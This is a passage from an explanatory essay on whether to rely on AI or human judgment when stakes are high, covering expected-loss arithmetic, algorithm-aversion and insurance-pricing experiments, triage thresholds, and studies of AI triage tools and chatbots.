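Suppose an AI succeeds at a task 70% of the time and a human expert 60%, and a failure by either costs the same amount, L. The expected loss is 0.3L with the AI and 0.4L with the human. Choosing the human therefore adds 0.1L to the expected loss, which is $10 when a failure costs $100 and $100,000 when it costs $1 million. Under these assumptions, higher stakes make it more expensive to choose the human.

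Risk aversion doesn't change this for a single decision. Either choice can end in success or in the same failure, but failure is less likely with the AI, so someone who dreads it more has more reason to choose the AI.

### Six services with the same odds

Filiz and colleagues used these same success rates in an experiment with 143 students at a German university. Each student imagined running a business that offers one of six services, and chose whether an algorithm or human experts would carry it out. The student then drew a card from a pack of ten. Seven cards in the algorithm's pack paid €4, compared with six in the experts' pack, so choosing the experts cut the expected payment from €2.80 to €2.40, whatever the service was. Before choosing, students rated how serious the decision was on a scale from 0 to 10.

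| Service | Average seriousness | Share choosing the human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating MRI scans | 9.4 | 46% |
| Driving passengers | 8.9 | 48% |
| Assessing criminal case files | 8.7 | 55% |
| Selecting recipes | 7.9 | 39% |
| Matching people for dates | 6.3 | 25% |
| Forecasting the weather | 5.5 | 24% |

Filiz and colleagues had predicted that people would think harder about serious decisions and so choose the better option more often. Instead, people chose it less often. In the three most serious scenarios, 49% of students chose the human experts, compared with 29% in the other three. The researchers call this the "tragedy of algorithm aversion", because the aversion is most common where it can do the most damage.

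The gap of 20 percentage points has a margin of error of about 16 points either way, and the services differ in more than seriousness. Filiz and colleagues tried all ten ways of dividing the six services into two groups of three. Dividing them by seriousness gave the clearest difference (p = 0.014), but dividing them by how widely algorithms already do the job came close (p = 0.056). Some students may have doubted that a self-driving car succeeds more often than a driver, despite the instructions. Filiz and colleagues also cite earlier studies with conflicting findings on whether the seriousness of a task affects people's attitudes to algorithms.

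Under the strict definition of aversion, the students made a mistake every time they chose the experts. They may have cared about the imagined patients and defendants as well as the money, but that concern alone doesn't justify choosing the experts, since patients would also be better off with a 70% success rate than with 60%. A student would need another reason, such as believing that people accused of a crime are entitled to have a human read their file.

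Acting on such a belief cost 40 cents, the same as insisting on a human weather forecaster would have. The experiment varied the seriousness of the story but kept the real stakes fixed, so it can't show how many students would have stuck with their choice if it had cost them €400. Filiz and colleagues doubt that paying €8 instead of €4 would have changed much, but they leave that for others to test.

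### When the AI's failures cost more

The AI loses its advantage if its failures are sufficiently worse than the human's. If the AI succeeds 70% of the time and the human 60%, their expected losses are equal when an AI failure is 0.4 / 0.3 = 1.33 times as bad as a human failure. Above that ratio, the human is the better choice. With success rates of 99% and 98%, the AI's failures would have to be more than twice as bad for the human to be the better choice.

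Suppose a missed tumour costs $100,000 if it goes unnoticed for a year and $40,000 if somebody catches it within weeks. A radiologist notes when she is unsure, so her colleagues catch half of her misses within weeks. Nobody rechecks scans that the software has cleared. Her average miss then costs $70,000 and the software's costs $100,000, which is 1.43 times as much. The software fails on 30% of scans and she fails on 40%, but the expected loss per scan is still higher with the software, at $30,000 compared with $28,000.

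Multiplying all of these costs by ten would leave the radiologist ahead by the same proportion. If the ratio were 1.2, the software would be the better choice at any stakes. (The cost of a miss may also differ from that of a false alarm, which changes the threshold probability above which it is worth acting, but that applies to a human's predictions too.)

High stakes can still be a clue that the ratio is high. Hospitals and courts have had a long time to develop ways of catching human errors, such as second readings and appeals, and may have nothing similar for software errors. A hospital that suspects this should find out what happens after each kind of error. If the difference is that nobody re-reads the scans the software has read, re-reading some of them may be cheaper than giving up the software.

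### When failures come together

An organisation that uses one model for everything also has to consider whether the model's failures will happen at the same time. A hundred experts working separately will make mistakes in different cases, but a model that has learned something false about a new disease or a new kind of fraud may be wrong about every such case on the same day.

Suppose a firm has to make 100 large decisions and will go bankrupt if more than 80 of them fail. The success rates are still 70% and 60%.

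| Who decides | Expected failures | Chance of bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 experts, with independent failures | 40 | almost zero |
| One AI, with independent failures | 30 | almost zero |
| One AI that is right in every case or wrong in every case | 30 | 30% |
| The same AI for 50 decisions and experts for the other 50 | 35 | less than 0.1% |

If the AI's failures all happen at once, the firm should accept five extra failures on average to avoid a 30% chance of bankruptcy. The underwriting error that made 10,000 policies $400 too cheap was dangerous for the same reason.

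This is a good argument for limiting how many decisions depend on one model, but it is much less useful to an employee deciding a single case. She usually can't see how many other decisions depend on the model, and if her case is a small part of the total, the model's average success rate is what matters for it. The firm can better decide how to spread the risk, perhaps by using a second model, keeping more capital or assigning some cases to people. The contrast is also smaller in practice than in the table, because a model rarely fails everywhere at once and experts who trained together share some of their mistakes.

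### When nobody knows the success rates

A nurse in a real hospital seldom knows the software's success rate, and she may not know her own. Suppose she thinks the software is right either 50% or 90% of the time, and considers the two equally likely. For a single patient, this is equivalent to a known success rate of 70%, the average of the two. Under standard decision theory, she should therefore rely on the software as much as she would if she knew its success rate was 70%.

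In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns. One contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the other contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. A person bets on a colour and wins a prize if she draws it. Many people prefer to draw from the first urn whichever colour they bet on. No single set of probabilities fits these choices, because people who think red has less than a 50% chance in the second urn should think black has more than a 50% chance there, and should prefer that urn when betting on black. This pattern is the classic example of ambiguity aversion.

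Critics argue that a person has no reason to pay extra for the first urn, because she can toss a coin to decide which colour to bet on in the second. That gives her exactly a 50% chance of winning, whatever the mix is. Defenders of paying extra reply that when the evidence doesn't support any particular probability, nobody is obliged to act as though it did. On this view, a person may reasonably judge each option by the worst probability her evidence allows. Critics object that this rule can give a remote possibility as much influence as a likely one.

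Even the worst-case rule doesn't always favour the human. Suppose a hospital's evidence puts the software's success rate between 50% and 90% and the nurse's between 55% and 65%. The rule favours the nurse, because her worst case is 55% and the software's is 50%. But if nobody has measured the nurse's performance, her range might run from 40% to 80%, and the rule would favour the software. How bad a failure would be doesn't affect either comparison. Ambiguity aversion can support relying less on an AI whose record is less well known than the human's, but it does so at low stakes as well as high ones.

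#### How insurers price unknown odds

Professional insurers show ambiguity aversion too. In *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992) asked 469 North American actuaries to price a one-year warranty on a computer part that costs $100 to repair. Some actuaries read that experts agreed on the probability of a breakdown. Others received the same probability as their best estimate but read that experts disagreed about it. In some scenarios breakdowns were independent, and in others a single design flaw would make every unit fail. The table shows the average expected loss as a share of the price, so a lower figure means a higher price.

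| | Experts agree on the probability | Experts disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdowns are independent | 85% | 56% |
| Either every unit fails or none does | 60% | 36% |

If the expected loss is $1 per unit, 85% corresponds to a price of about $1.18 and 36% to about $2.78. Six actuaries refused to insure the part at all, and five of them had the combination in the bottom right of the table.

A cautious insurer has a good reason for some of the extra charge. Suppose one expert puts the probability of a breakdown at 10% and another puts it at 30%. If the second expert is right, every warranty is riskier than the average estimate of 20% implies. An error in the estimate affects all the policies at once, so uncertainty about the probability makes the total loss more variable. This reasoning doesn't apply when the units can only fail together, because the insurer then effectively faces one large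 risk. Hogarth and Kunreuther show that standard theory predicts no extra charge for disagreement among experts in that case, but the actuaries still added one.

They may have had practical reasons. A manager can suffer more from an insolvency than she gains from a good year, and actuaries have to justify their prices to underwriters. Insurers may also charge more because they fear attracting the customers they have underpriced.

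Later surveys found the same tendency. *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance* reports that 78 French actuaries set significantly higher premiums when the probability of a loss was ambiguous. In *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011) asked 80 US insurance professionals to price cover against floods, hurricanes and fires that would each lead to a $100,000 claim. Average premiums were lowest when two modelling firms both put the annual probability at 1%. They were 25% higher when both firms gave a range from 0.5% to 2%, and 30% higher when one said 0.5% and the other 2%.

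Simple averaging could account for most of those increases. The midpoint of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, so an insurer who used it would charge 25% more than at 1%, even without disliking ambiguity. Cabantous and colleagues checked for this, but they used an expected loss of $1,125, when a 1.25% chance of losing $100,000 comes to $1,250. The median premiums are better evidence of ambiguity aversion because they rose by at least 50%, which is more than averaging can explain.

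Hogarth and Kunreuther received notes from 70 actuaries explaining their reasoning. Despite the uncertainty, all 70 used the best available estimate, the expected loss, and 50 of them then charged more than that. The underwriter could likewise add a margin without giving the model less weight.

#### Finding out

An unknown success rate can even be a reason to try the AI. Suppose the software is right either 50% or 90% of the time, as before, and the nurse is right 60% of the time. The hospital could run the software on 50 patients without acting on its ratings, then compare the ratings with what happened. The software would get about 45 patients right if its success rate were 90%, but only about 25 if it were 50%. The hospital could then keep the software if it did well and go back to the nurse if it didn't. The hospital's expected success rate after the trial would be 75%, the average of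 90% and 60%, compared with 70% if it adopted the software without a trial and 60% if it relied on the nurse from the start.

### Paying for a check

A nurse who is worried about a prediction often has options besides relying on the software's judgment or her own. She can order a blood test or ask a doctor to look at the patient, and whether she should depends heavily on how much harm a mistake could cause.

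Suppose a test costs $500 and always gives the right answer. If the nurse would otherwise follow software that fails 30% of the time, the test saves an average of 30% of the cost of a failure, so it is worth ordering when a failure costs more than about $1,670. She should accept the software's rating without the test if a failure costs $200, but acting on the unchecked rating would be reckless if a failure costs $1 million, even if the software is the best adviser she has.

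A second opinion that costs $500 and reduces the failure rate from 30% to 20% is worth getting when a failure costs more than $5,000. But if the opinion could not change the decision, it would be worth nothing, however high the stakes.

Whether a prediction is worth checking also depends on its stated uncertainty. If the software has only a 1% chance of being wrong, the perfect test is worth $500 only when a failure costs more than $50,000. So a prediction that is both uncertain and important deserves a check, while one that is only uncertain or only important may not. The nurse's unaided judgment, with a failure rate of 40%, needs checking once a failure costs more than $1,250, a lower threshold than for the software.

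Checking also reduces her reliance in the right cases, without her having to guess which ratings are wrong. If the test agrees with the software, her final decision still follows the software's rating. She departs from it only when the test contradicts it, which, with a perfect test, happens only when the software is wrong.

Sometimes waiting would harm the patient. Suppose a second opinion would again reduce the failure rate by 10 percentage points, but the delay would add a 12% chance of the same harm. The delay would do more harm than the opinion prevents, however high the stakes, because both effects grow in proportion to L. If the delay added only a 4% chance of harm, the net benefit would be 6 points, and the opinion would be worth $500 once a failure cost more than about $8,330. In an emergency, following the better adviser at once may therefore be the best available response even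 when the stakes are very high.

### Stakes and standards of evidence

Some philosophers believe that whether a person knows something depends partly on what would happen if she were wrong, a view called pragmatic encroachment. Jason Stanley defends a version of it in *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005), using the example of a woman who wants to deposit a cheque and remembers that her bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. If it hardly matters when she deposits the cheque, she seems to know that the bank will be open this Saturday. If she has an urgent bill to pay and too little in her account, the same memory no longer seems enough for her to know this, and she ought to check. Opponents say that the stakes change what she should do, but not what she knows.

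Philosophers of science make a related argument about accepting hypotheses. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that since evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, a scientist has to decide how much is enough, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Heather Douglas developed this idea, known as inductive risk, and argued that the consequences of error also matter for choices made earlier in research. For example, pathologists studying dioxin's effects on rats have to decide whether to count a borderline growth as a tumour, and each way of being wrong has different consequences for public health.

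These arguments support a radiologist who won't treat "no tumour" as established just because it is the output of software with a 70% success rate. But they apply equally to her own judgment. If she is right 60% of the time, she shouldn't treat her own answer as established either. When the two answers disagree and neither meets the standard, she should look for more evidence, as Hannah should. If no more is available, she still has to act, and she can choose the more probable answer without claiming to know that it is true.

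One answer can fairly require stronger evidence than the other. If missing a tumour is much worse than ordering an unnecessary scan, "no tumour" needs more support than "tumour", whether the radiologist or the software proposes it. This is a reason to follow the software when it flags a scan that the radiologist would have cleared.

By Woods's principle, a hospital deciding whether to let software take over a dangerous task has to compare the software with the radiologist it would replace, so the danger alone doesn't justify demanding especially strong evidence. The hospital may still have good reasons to start from its existing practice, such as a long record of how radiologists fail and established ways of limiting the damage. But those are reasons to think that radiologists' failures are better understood or less harmful, and they would be just as relevant to a low-stakes task.

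### Experiments that raise the stakes

If people took more care when the stakes were higher, they might get better at telling good advice from bad. Three sets of experiments have tested this by varying participants' bonuses. None let participants pay for a test or a second opinion, so they mainly had to choose between the AI's answer, their own and, in one case, giving no answer.

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *Raising the Stakes*, gave online workers a hotel-review task modelled on the one that Schemmer and colleagues used, again with an AI that was wrong about half of the reviews. In the first experiment, 40 participants expected fixed pay, and 45 stood to lose 80 cents of a $2 bonus for each error on high-stakes reviews and 10 cents of a $1 bonus for each error on low-stakes ones.

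On high-stakes reviews, people who started with a wrong answer switched to the AI's correct one more often than people on fixed pay did. People who started with the right answer resisted wrong advice about as often as those on fixed pay. Haduong and Smith conclude that high stakes lead to more appropriate reliance. But the effect was tiny (0.023 on a scale from −1 to 1), and accuracy was 48% both on high-stakes reviews and under fixed pay. On low-stakes reviews, participants resisted wrong advice less often than those on fixed pay. In a second experiment, with 76 people and an AI that also explained its advice, the benefit of high stakes was no longer distinguishable from chance.

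A later experiment found that high stakes made people more likely to follow bad advice. In *Raising the Stakes* (a separate paper with the same main title), Johnson (2026) asked participants to diagnose an invented bone disease in creatures made of blocks. They judged 40 "X-rays" alone, then again with advice from an AI that was right about 28 of them. For one group, the disease was mild and the possible bonus was £1.50. For the other, it was life-threatening and the bonus was £4.50, but participants needed higher accuracy to keep all of it.

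The analysis covered 52 people. With the AI's advice, the high-stakes group spent longer on each diagnosis than the low-stakes group but wasn't more accurate, and it gave wrong diagnoses more often when the AI was wrong. When participants first made a correct diagnosis and then received wrong advice, they typically kept 33% of their correct answers at high stakes and 42% at low stakes, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054).

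Taking longer seems to have helped only at low stakes. In that group, an increase of one standard deviation in decision time roughly tripled the odds that a participant would keep a correct diagnosis despite wrong advice. In the high-stakes group, the estimated benefit of extra time was almost zero. Johnson suggests that people under pressure may doubt their own judgment or want to share responsibility with the AI. But participants chose how long to take, so harder images could explain part of the pattern. The two groups also rated the importance of the diagnoses about equally, so it is unclear how much more the high-stakes group felt was at stake.

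People used an AI less at higher stakes when they could decline to answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 participants, who answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for saying they didn't know. The table shows how results changed from no stakes to these stakes.

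| How the AI's advice and the payment rule appeared | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, rule shown once | 17% → 21% | 1% → 2% | 28% → 33% | 10% → 17% |
| Advice on request, rule shown with every question | 32% → 41% | 2% → 8% | 28% → 27% | 11% → 16% |
| Advice shown automatically, rule shown with every question | 35% → 39% | 1% → 7% | 27% → 27% | 7% → 14% |

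When advice was optional, participants with money at stake asked for it less often, on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4 in one experiment and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in the other. They also gave more correct answers, but still said "I don't know" far less often than people without an AI. In the experiment that measured confidence, access to the AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale when nothing was at stake, and from 38 to 74 when money was.

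This confidence cost participants money. Under the payment rules, giving an answer was worthwhile only if it had more than a 50% chance of being correct. Based on the figures in the table, participants with the AI lost about six cents per question on average and those without it lost about one cent, so both groups would have done better by saying "I don't know" every time.

Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately used an AI that gave bad answers, so anything that made participants rely on it less was likely to help them. The participants didn't know this, and expecting good answers was reasonable, since several more advanced models the researchers tried got most of the questions right. If people had used one of those models, asking for advice less often when money was at stake would have lowered their accuracy, unless they skipped the advice mainly on questions they could answer better themselves.

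## Medical triage and errors of unequal cost

A triage nurse can under-triage, giving a patient a lower priority than the illness calls for, or over-triage, giving a higher one. Under-triage might leave a man with a burst appendix in the waiting room, while over-triage might pull a doctor away from other patients to see someone with indigestion. Counting correct decisions, as in the nurse's hundred disputes with her software, gives both errors equal weight. When one error is much worse than the other, the nurse often does better to act on a possibility even though it probably isn't true.

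### The threshold probability

Let p be the probability that a patient has an emergency, c_U the cost of missing it, and c_O the cost of a needless escalation, meaning that a patient who could have waited goes straight to a doctor. If the nurse lets the patient wait, the expected cost is p × c_U. If she escalates, it is (1 − p) × c_O. Escalating is cheaper when

(1 − p) × c_O < p × c_U

which rearranges to

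p > c_O / (c_O + c_U)

The right-hand side is the threshold probability. If a missed emergency is 19 times as bad as a needless escalation, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 19) = 5%. The nurse should then escalate a patient who is 94% likely to be fine, because the 6% chance of an emergency is above the threshold.

This helps to settle the case of the nurse who moved a patient up the queue because her software rated him "not urgent" at only 60% confidence. If that figure is calibrated, he has a 40% chance of being urgent, which is eight times the threshold. Escalating him would be right even if a missed emergency were only twice as bad as a needless escalation. The nurse accepted the software's probability but rejected the label "not urgent", which suits a hospital only if both errors are about equally bad. A researcher who counted disagreements would still record that she relied less on the software.

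The two nurses who each disputed 40 of 100 such ratings also look different when some errors are worse than others. Nurse A disputed a rating when she saw a warning sign, and Nurse B disputed ratings more or less at random. The figures below are in units of one needless escalation.

| | Missed emergencies | Needless escalations | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every "not urgent" rating | 40 | 0 | 760 |
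| Nurse B | 24 | 24 | 480 |
| Nurse A | 10 | 10 | 200 |
| Escalate all 100 patients | 0 | 60 | 60 |

Nurse B sorts fewer patients correctly than the software does, but she reduces the cost of errors by more than a third. She does this without noticing anything useful about individual patients. Each time she overrules a "not urgent" rating, she sends a patient to a doctor, and a 40% risk is high enough to justify that for every patient in this group. Even Nurse A, who is much more perceptive, would do better to escalate them all.

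### Which way caution points

Nurse B benefits only because all the ratings she disputes are "not urgent." If she were equally suspicious of "urgent" ratings, she would leave emergencies in the waiting room.

The same thing happens when a nurse combines her own probability estimate with the software's. Suppose the software's estimate should get a weight of 0.8, but she finds it too uncertain and gives it 0.2.

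| | Nurse's estimate | Software's estimate | Blend at a weight of 0.8 | Blend at a weight of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First patient | 3% | 12% | 10.2%, escalate | 4.8%, wait |
| Second patient | 8% | 2% | 3.2%, wait | 6.8%, escalate |

Because she discounts the AI's prediction, she has the first patient wait and escalates the second. As with the underwriter's prices, giving the AI less weight only moves her towards her own estimate. For the first patient, the expected cost of waiting is 0.102 × 19 = 1.94, against 0.90 for escalating, so the discount raises the expected cost by 1.04 units. For the second patient, the increase is only 0.36 units, because escalating someone who could have waited is a fairly minor mistake.

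A nurse who wants to avoid missed emergencies could instead escalate whenever either estimate is above 5%. This rule favors escalation, and it would send both patients to a doctor. She loses little by following it when she has no idea which estimate is better, since an equal average gives 7.5% for the first patient and exactly 5% for the second. But if she knows that the software should get a weight of 0.8, the second patient's risk is 3.2% and he can wait. The 5% threshold already accounts for the harm of a missed emergency, so acting on the higher estimate would count that harm twice.

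### A wide range around 12%

Suppose the software shows a 12% risk for the first patient, with a range from 0% to 24%. The 12% already accounts for luck, because it estimates how often patients like this one turn out to have an emergency. The range around it describes what the model hasn't learned about such patients, whereas most of the range around the insurance customer's predicted cost was luck. A range around a probability is therefore a better guide to how much to rely on the prediction than a range around a dollar figure.

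If the nurse has no estimate of her own, the range shouldn't change what she does now, because only the average risk matters, as with the software's unknown success rate. If the risk is equally likely to be 2% or 22%, she should treat it as 12% and escalate.

The range can change the decision if she has a better estimate to fall back on. Suppose her own estimates are typically off by three percentage points. If the software's are typically off by 1.5 points, the formula for the underwriter's best weight gives the software a weight of 9 / (2.25 + 9) = 0.8, and the combined estimate of the patient's risk is 10.2%. If the software's estimates are typically off by six points, which fits a range from 0% to 24%, its weight falls to 9 / (36 + 9) = 0.2. The combined estimate is then 4.8%, so he can wait, and giving the software a low weight is good calibration. But if her own estimates are also off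 by six points, the weight is 0.5, the combined estimate is 7.5% and she should escalate. The wide range justifies a low weight only if she has grounds to believe that her own range would be narrower, and few nurses have had their probability estimates scored.

More often, a wide range is a reason to get more information. Suppose a quick blood test would show whether the patient belongs to a group with a 2% risk or one with a 22% risk. Without the test, the nurse escalates, at an expected cost of 0.88 units. With it, she lets him wait if the risk is 2%, at a cost of 0.38, and escalates if it is 22%, at a cost of 0.78. The average is 0.58, so the test is worth up to 0.30 of a needless escalation. If the two possible risks were 9% and 15%, she would escalate either way, so narrowing the range is useful only if it crosses the threshold for escalation. If the test takes time, she should treat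 the patient as urgent until the result arrives.

A wide range around a low risk estimate deserves more attention than a wide range around 12%. Suppose the software displays the most likely risk, 3%, but there is a one in five chance that the patient has a rare condition that raises his risk to 18%. His average risk is 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 18% = 6%, so a nurse who looks only at the 3% would wrongly let him wait.

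### Full beds and disputed costs

A fixed 5% threshold assumes that escalating one patient doesn't harm another. In a crowded department, any patient who goes to the front delays the others, whether or not he turns out to be ill. If each escalation imposes an extra cost of d on other patients, the nurse should escalate when 19p > (1 − p) + d, or

p > (1 + d) / 20

If d equals one needless escalation, the threshold rises from 5% to 10%. If d equals two, the threshold is 15%, and even a patient whose risk is known to be 12% should wait. When only one bed is left, giving it to one patient as a precaution puts the next at risk, so the nurse should compare patients and give the bed to whoever would suffer most by waiting.

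People also disagree about how much worse a missed emergency is than a needless escalation. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and both patients wait because the nurse's discounted blends (4.8% and 6.8%) are below it. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1% and both patients go to a doctor. The ratio may depend on who estimates it. Levin (2026) modeled the economics of AI tools that make emergency departments more efficient and found that the tools' estimated financial value varied greatly with the method of counting costs. The usual policy-level methods gave a much lower value than a hospital manager would see.

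Even a department that has never discussed how the harm of a missed emergency compares with that of a needless escalation applies some ratio between them. If its nurses regularly escalate patients at a 10% risk but not at 8%, they are treating a missed emergency as between 9 and 11.5 times as bad as a needless escalation. Stating the ratio openly at least lets people argue about it. For many patients, the exact ratio matters less than it may seem. Anyone with a 40% risk, for example, should be escalated at any ratio above 1.5, unless beds are scarce.

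### An experiment on skin cancer

Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, studied people who had to weigh these errors without being told how serious each one was. They asked 50 people with no training in skin-cancer diagnosis to judge 15 photographs of skin, three of which showed melanoma. Participants learned the warning signs, gave a first answer for each photograph, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. The AI was right about 12 of the 15.

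Participants first judged that 59% of the photographs showed cancer, but only 20% did. These first answers were right 53% of the time, and 321 of the 353 errors were false alarms. Participants disagreed with the AI in half of all cases and switched to its answer in 53% of those. The odds of switching were 60% lower from cancer to benign than from benign to cancer (odds ratio 0.40, 95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.78).

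Participants' final answers were right 67% of the time, while the AI alone would have been right 80% of the time. Cao and colleagues think participants could have relied on the AI better, and note that false alarms cause anxiety, expense and sometimes unnecessary surgery. Weighting the errors changes this comparison. The table applies the 19-to-1 ratio to the 750 answers, counting the AI's 15 answers once for each participant.

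| | Correct | False alarms | Missed cancers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' first answers | 53% | 321 | 32 | 929 |
| Participants' final answers | 67% | 215 | 34 | 861 |
| AI alone | 80% | 100 | 50 | 1,050 |
| Calling every photograph cancer | 20% | 600 | 0 | 600 |

By this count, untrained people who were only slightly more accurate than chance did better than the AI, because they missed fewer cancers. The AI would do better than their first answers only if a missed cancer were less than about 12 times as bad as a false alarm. Their resistance to reassurance also makes sense. The AI called 11 of the photographs benign and one of them was melanoma, so "benign" still left a 9% chance of cancer, which is above the threshold and suggests that participants were, if anything, not cautious enough.

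These results depend heavily on a single photograph. Had the AI recognised the third melanoma, its cost would have been 100 instead of 1,050, and participants should clearly have copied it. They had no way to know how often it missed cancers. Cao and colleagues found the effect of first answers in an analysis they hadn't planned in advance. They suggest that the gravity of cancer made people cautious, but they had no low-stakes task for comparison, and everyone received the same $8 gift card however well they did. Participants might instead have seen warning signs everywhere because they had just memorised five of them.

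### Software in clinics and emergency departments

Research on how AI triage affects real patients is still limited. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, a systematic review, included six studies published between 2020 and 2025, each with 146 to 22,272 patients. Most other studies measure how often software agrees with professionals.

Some studies suggest that a nurse shouldn't assume her own judgment is better than the AI's. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared nurses' and chatbots' triage ratings of about 1,500 children with physicians' ratings. Nurses gave the same rating as the physicians for 53% of the children, ChatGPT 4o for 76% and Grok 3 for 47%. A nurse would have had good reason to give ChatGPT's ratings a lot of weight but not Grok's, although the two chatbots might look alike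 to her. The study used physicians' ratings as the standard, not what later happened to the children, so some of the nurses' disagreements may have been justified.

Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* describes a larger study that compared a model with more than 500 nurses at seven hospitals, over two months and nearly 50,000 visits. Both predicted which patients the hospital would admit, and the study checked those predictions against actual admissions. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not significantly improve accuracy, so on average the nurses seem to have contributed little extra information about admission. However, admission is a poor measure of urgency. A patient with a severe allergic reaction may need a doctor within minutes and go home the same evening, while a frail patient may need a bed but not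 urgent treatment.

In primary care, the software tends to err towards caution. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, another systematic review, reports under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2% and over-triage rates from 8% to 29%. The lowest under-triage figure may reflect a stricter definition that counted only harmful cases. None of the reviewed studies reported a serious adverse event attributed to AI triage. This is only partly reassuring, because such events are rare and the smallest study assessed 126 cases.

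The review also includes some evidence on how closely patients follow the advice. In one study, 60% of the people the software over-triaged intended to follow its advice. In another, 53% of those advised to seek emergency care made no emergency visit within 48 hours. Some of them may have been right not to go, so the figure doesn't show how many ignored a good warning.

Older symptom-checker apps give many false alarms by design. Their designers generally prefer catching emergencies to avoiding needless visits, according to *Patient Navigation Behavior in a Symptom-Based Self-Triage Mobile App*. A user who knows this can reasonably discount "see a doctor" more than "stay at home", because an app with a low threshold provides only weak evidence of serious illness when it gives the first answer, but fairly strong evidence that nothing is wrong when it gives the second.

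### Chatbots that advise the public

General chatbots don't seem to lean as clearly towards caution. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot that advises the public on their health, including how soon to see a doctor. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex, and compared its advice with the judgment of three physicians.

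In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. It also recommended too much care in 83 of 128 responses to complaints that people could have managed at home. When physicians thought either an immediate emergency visit or an appointment within 48 hours would be reasonable, ChatGPT Health recommended the appointment 73% of the time. If competent doctors can't rule out that someone belongs in an emergency department, the chance of an emergency is probably above 5%, so going would be the better choice if a missed emergency is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary visit.

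The 64 responses, 33 of which were errors, came from only four cases covering an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, so they don't give a general failure rate. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In an extra test with strokes, severe allergic reactions and two other well-known emergencies, ChatGPT Health did not under-triage in any of 128 responses. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the research team's own announcement, stresses that the results don't mean people should abandon such tools, but advises going straight to medical care for symptoms such as chest pain or shortness of breath.

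Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, argue that much of the failure rate came from the format of the original test, which made the chatbot pick one of four letters and forbade it to ask questions. They gave the same 60 cases to six other leading models, but not to ChatGPT Health itself. On the four emergency cases, the models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original instructions and 50% of the time when they answered in free text. In all of the free-text errors, the models advised seeing a doctor the same day, which the four-point scale counts as less than an emergency. On an asthma case that the researchers wrote themselves, free text reduced under-triage instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could write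 freely.

About 60% of the free-text answers gave advice that depended on something the patient had to check or report. This is sensible when the risk could be above or below the threshold, provided the patient does the check. A test that allows only one message can't show whether the patient would do it.

Later models still miss emergencies in written tests. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that, among 50 responses to high-risk cases involving breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged four, Gemini 3.5 Flash eight and Grok 4.1 eleven. Across all 150 responses per model, over-triage was about as common as under-triage for ChatGPT-5.5 and less common for the other two. A system built around a 5% threshold would normally produce many more false alarms than misses, so users can't assume that these chatbots' answers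 already include a safety margin.

A user cannot rely on a chatbot's stated confidence to identify bad advice. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), researchers asked each chatbot to rate its confidence when giving advice. Of 1,665 ratings, 95.6% were "high", including the ratings for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots under-triaged. A user who discounted the advice only when the chatbot expressed doubt would have accepted all 23 errors.

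The value of medical advice depends on how people use it as well as on its quality. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK and asked what they would do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult one of three older chatbots, and the rest used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. When the researchers gave the chatbots the full scenarios directly, the chatbots' answers had the right level of urgency 56% of the time on average. People who used the chatbots were right less than 45% of the time, no better than those without them.

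Ignoring good advice was only part of the reason. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, the person's first message left out important information. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Under these conditions, a user should rely on the chatbot's answer less than the 56% accuracy on full scenarios suggests.

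In Bean and colleagues' study, people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the scenarios were, whereas the novices in the skin-cancer experiment overestimated the danger. Relying less on an AI would therefore tend to produce missed emergencies in the first study and false alarms in the second.

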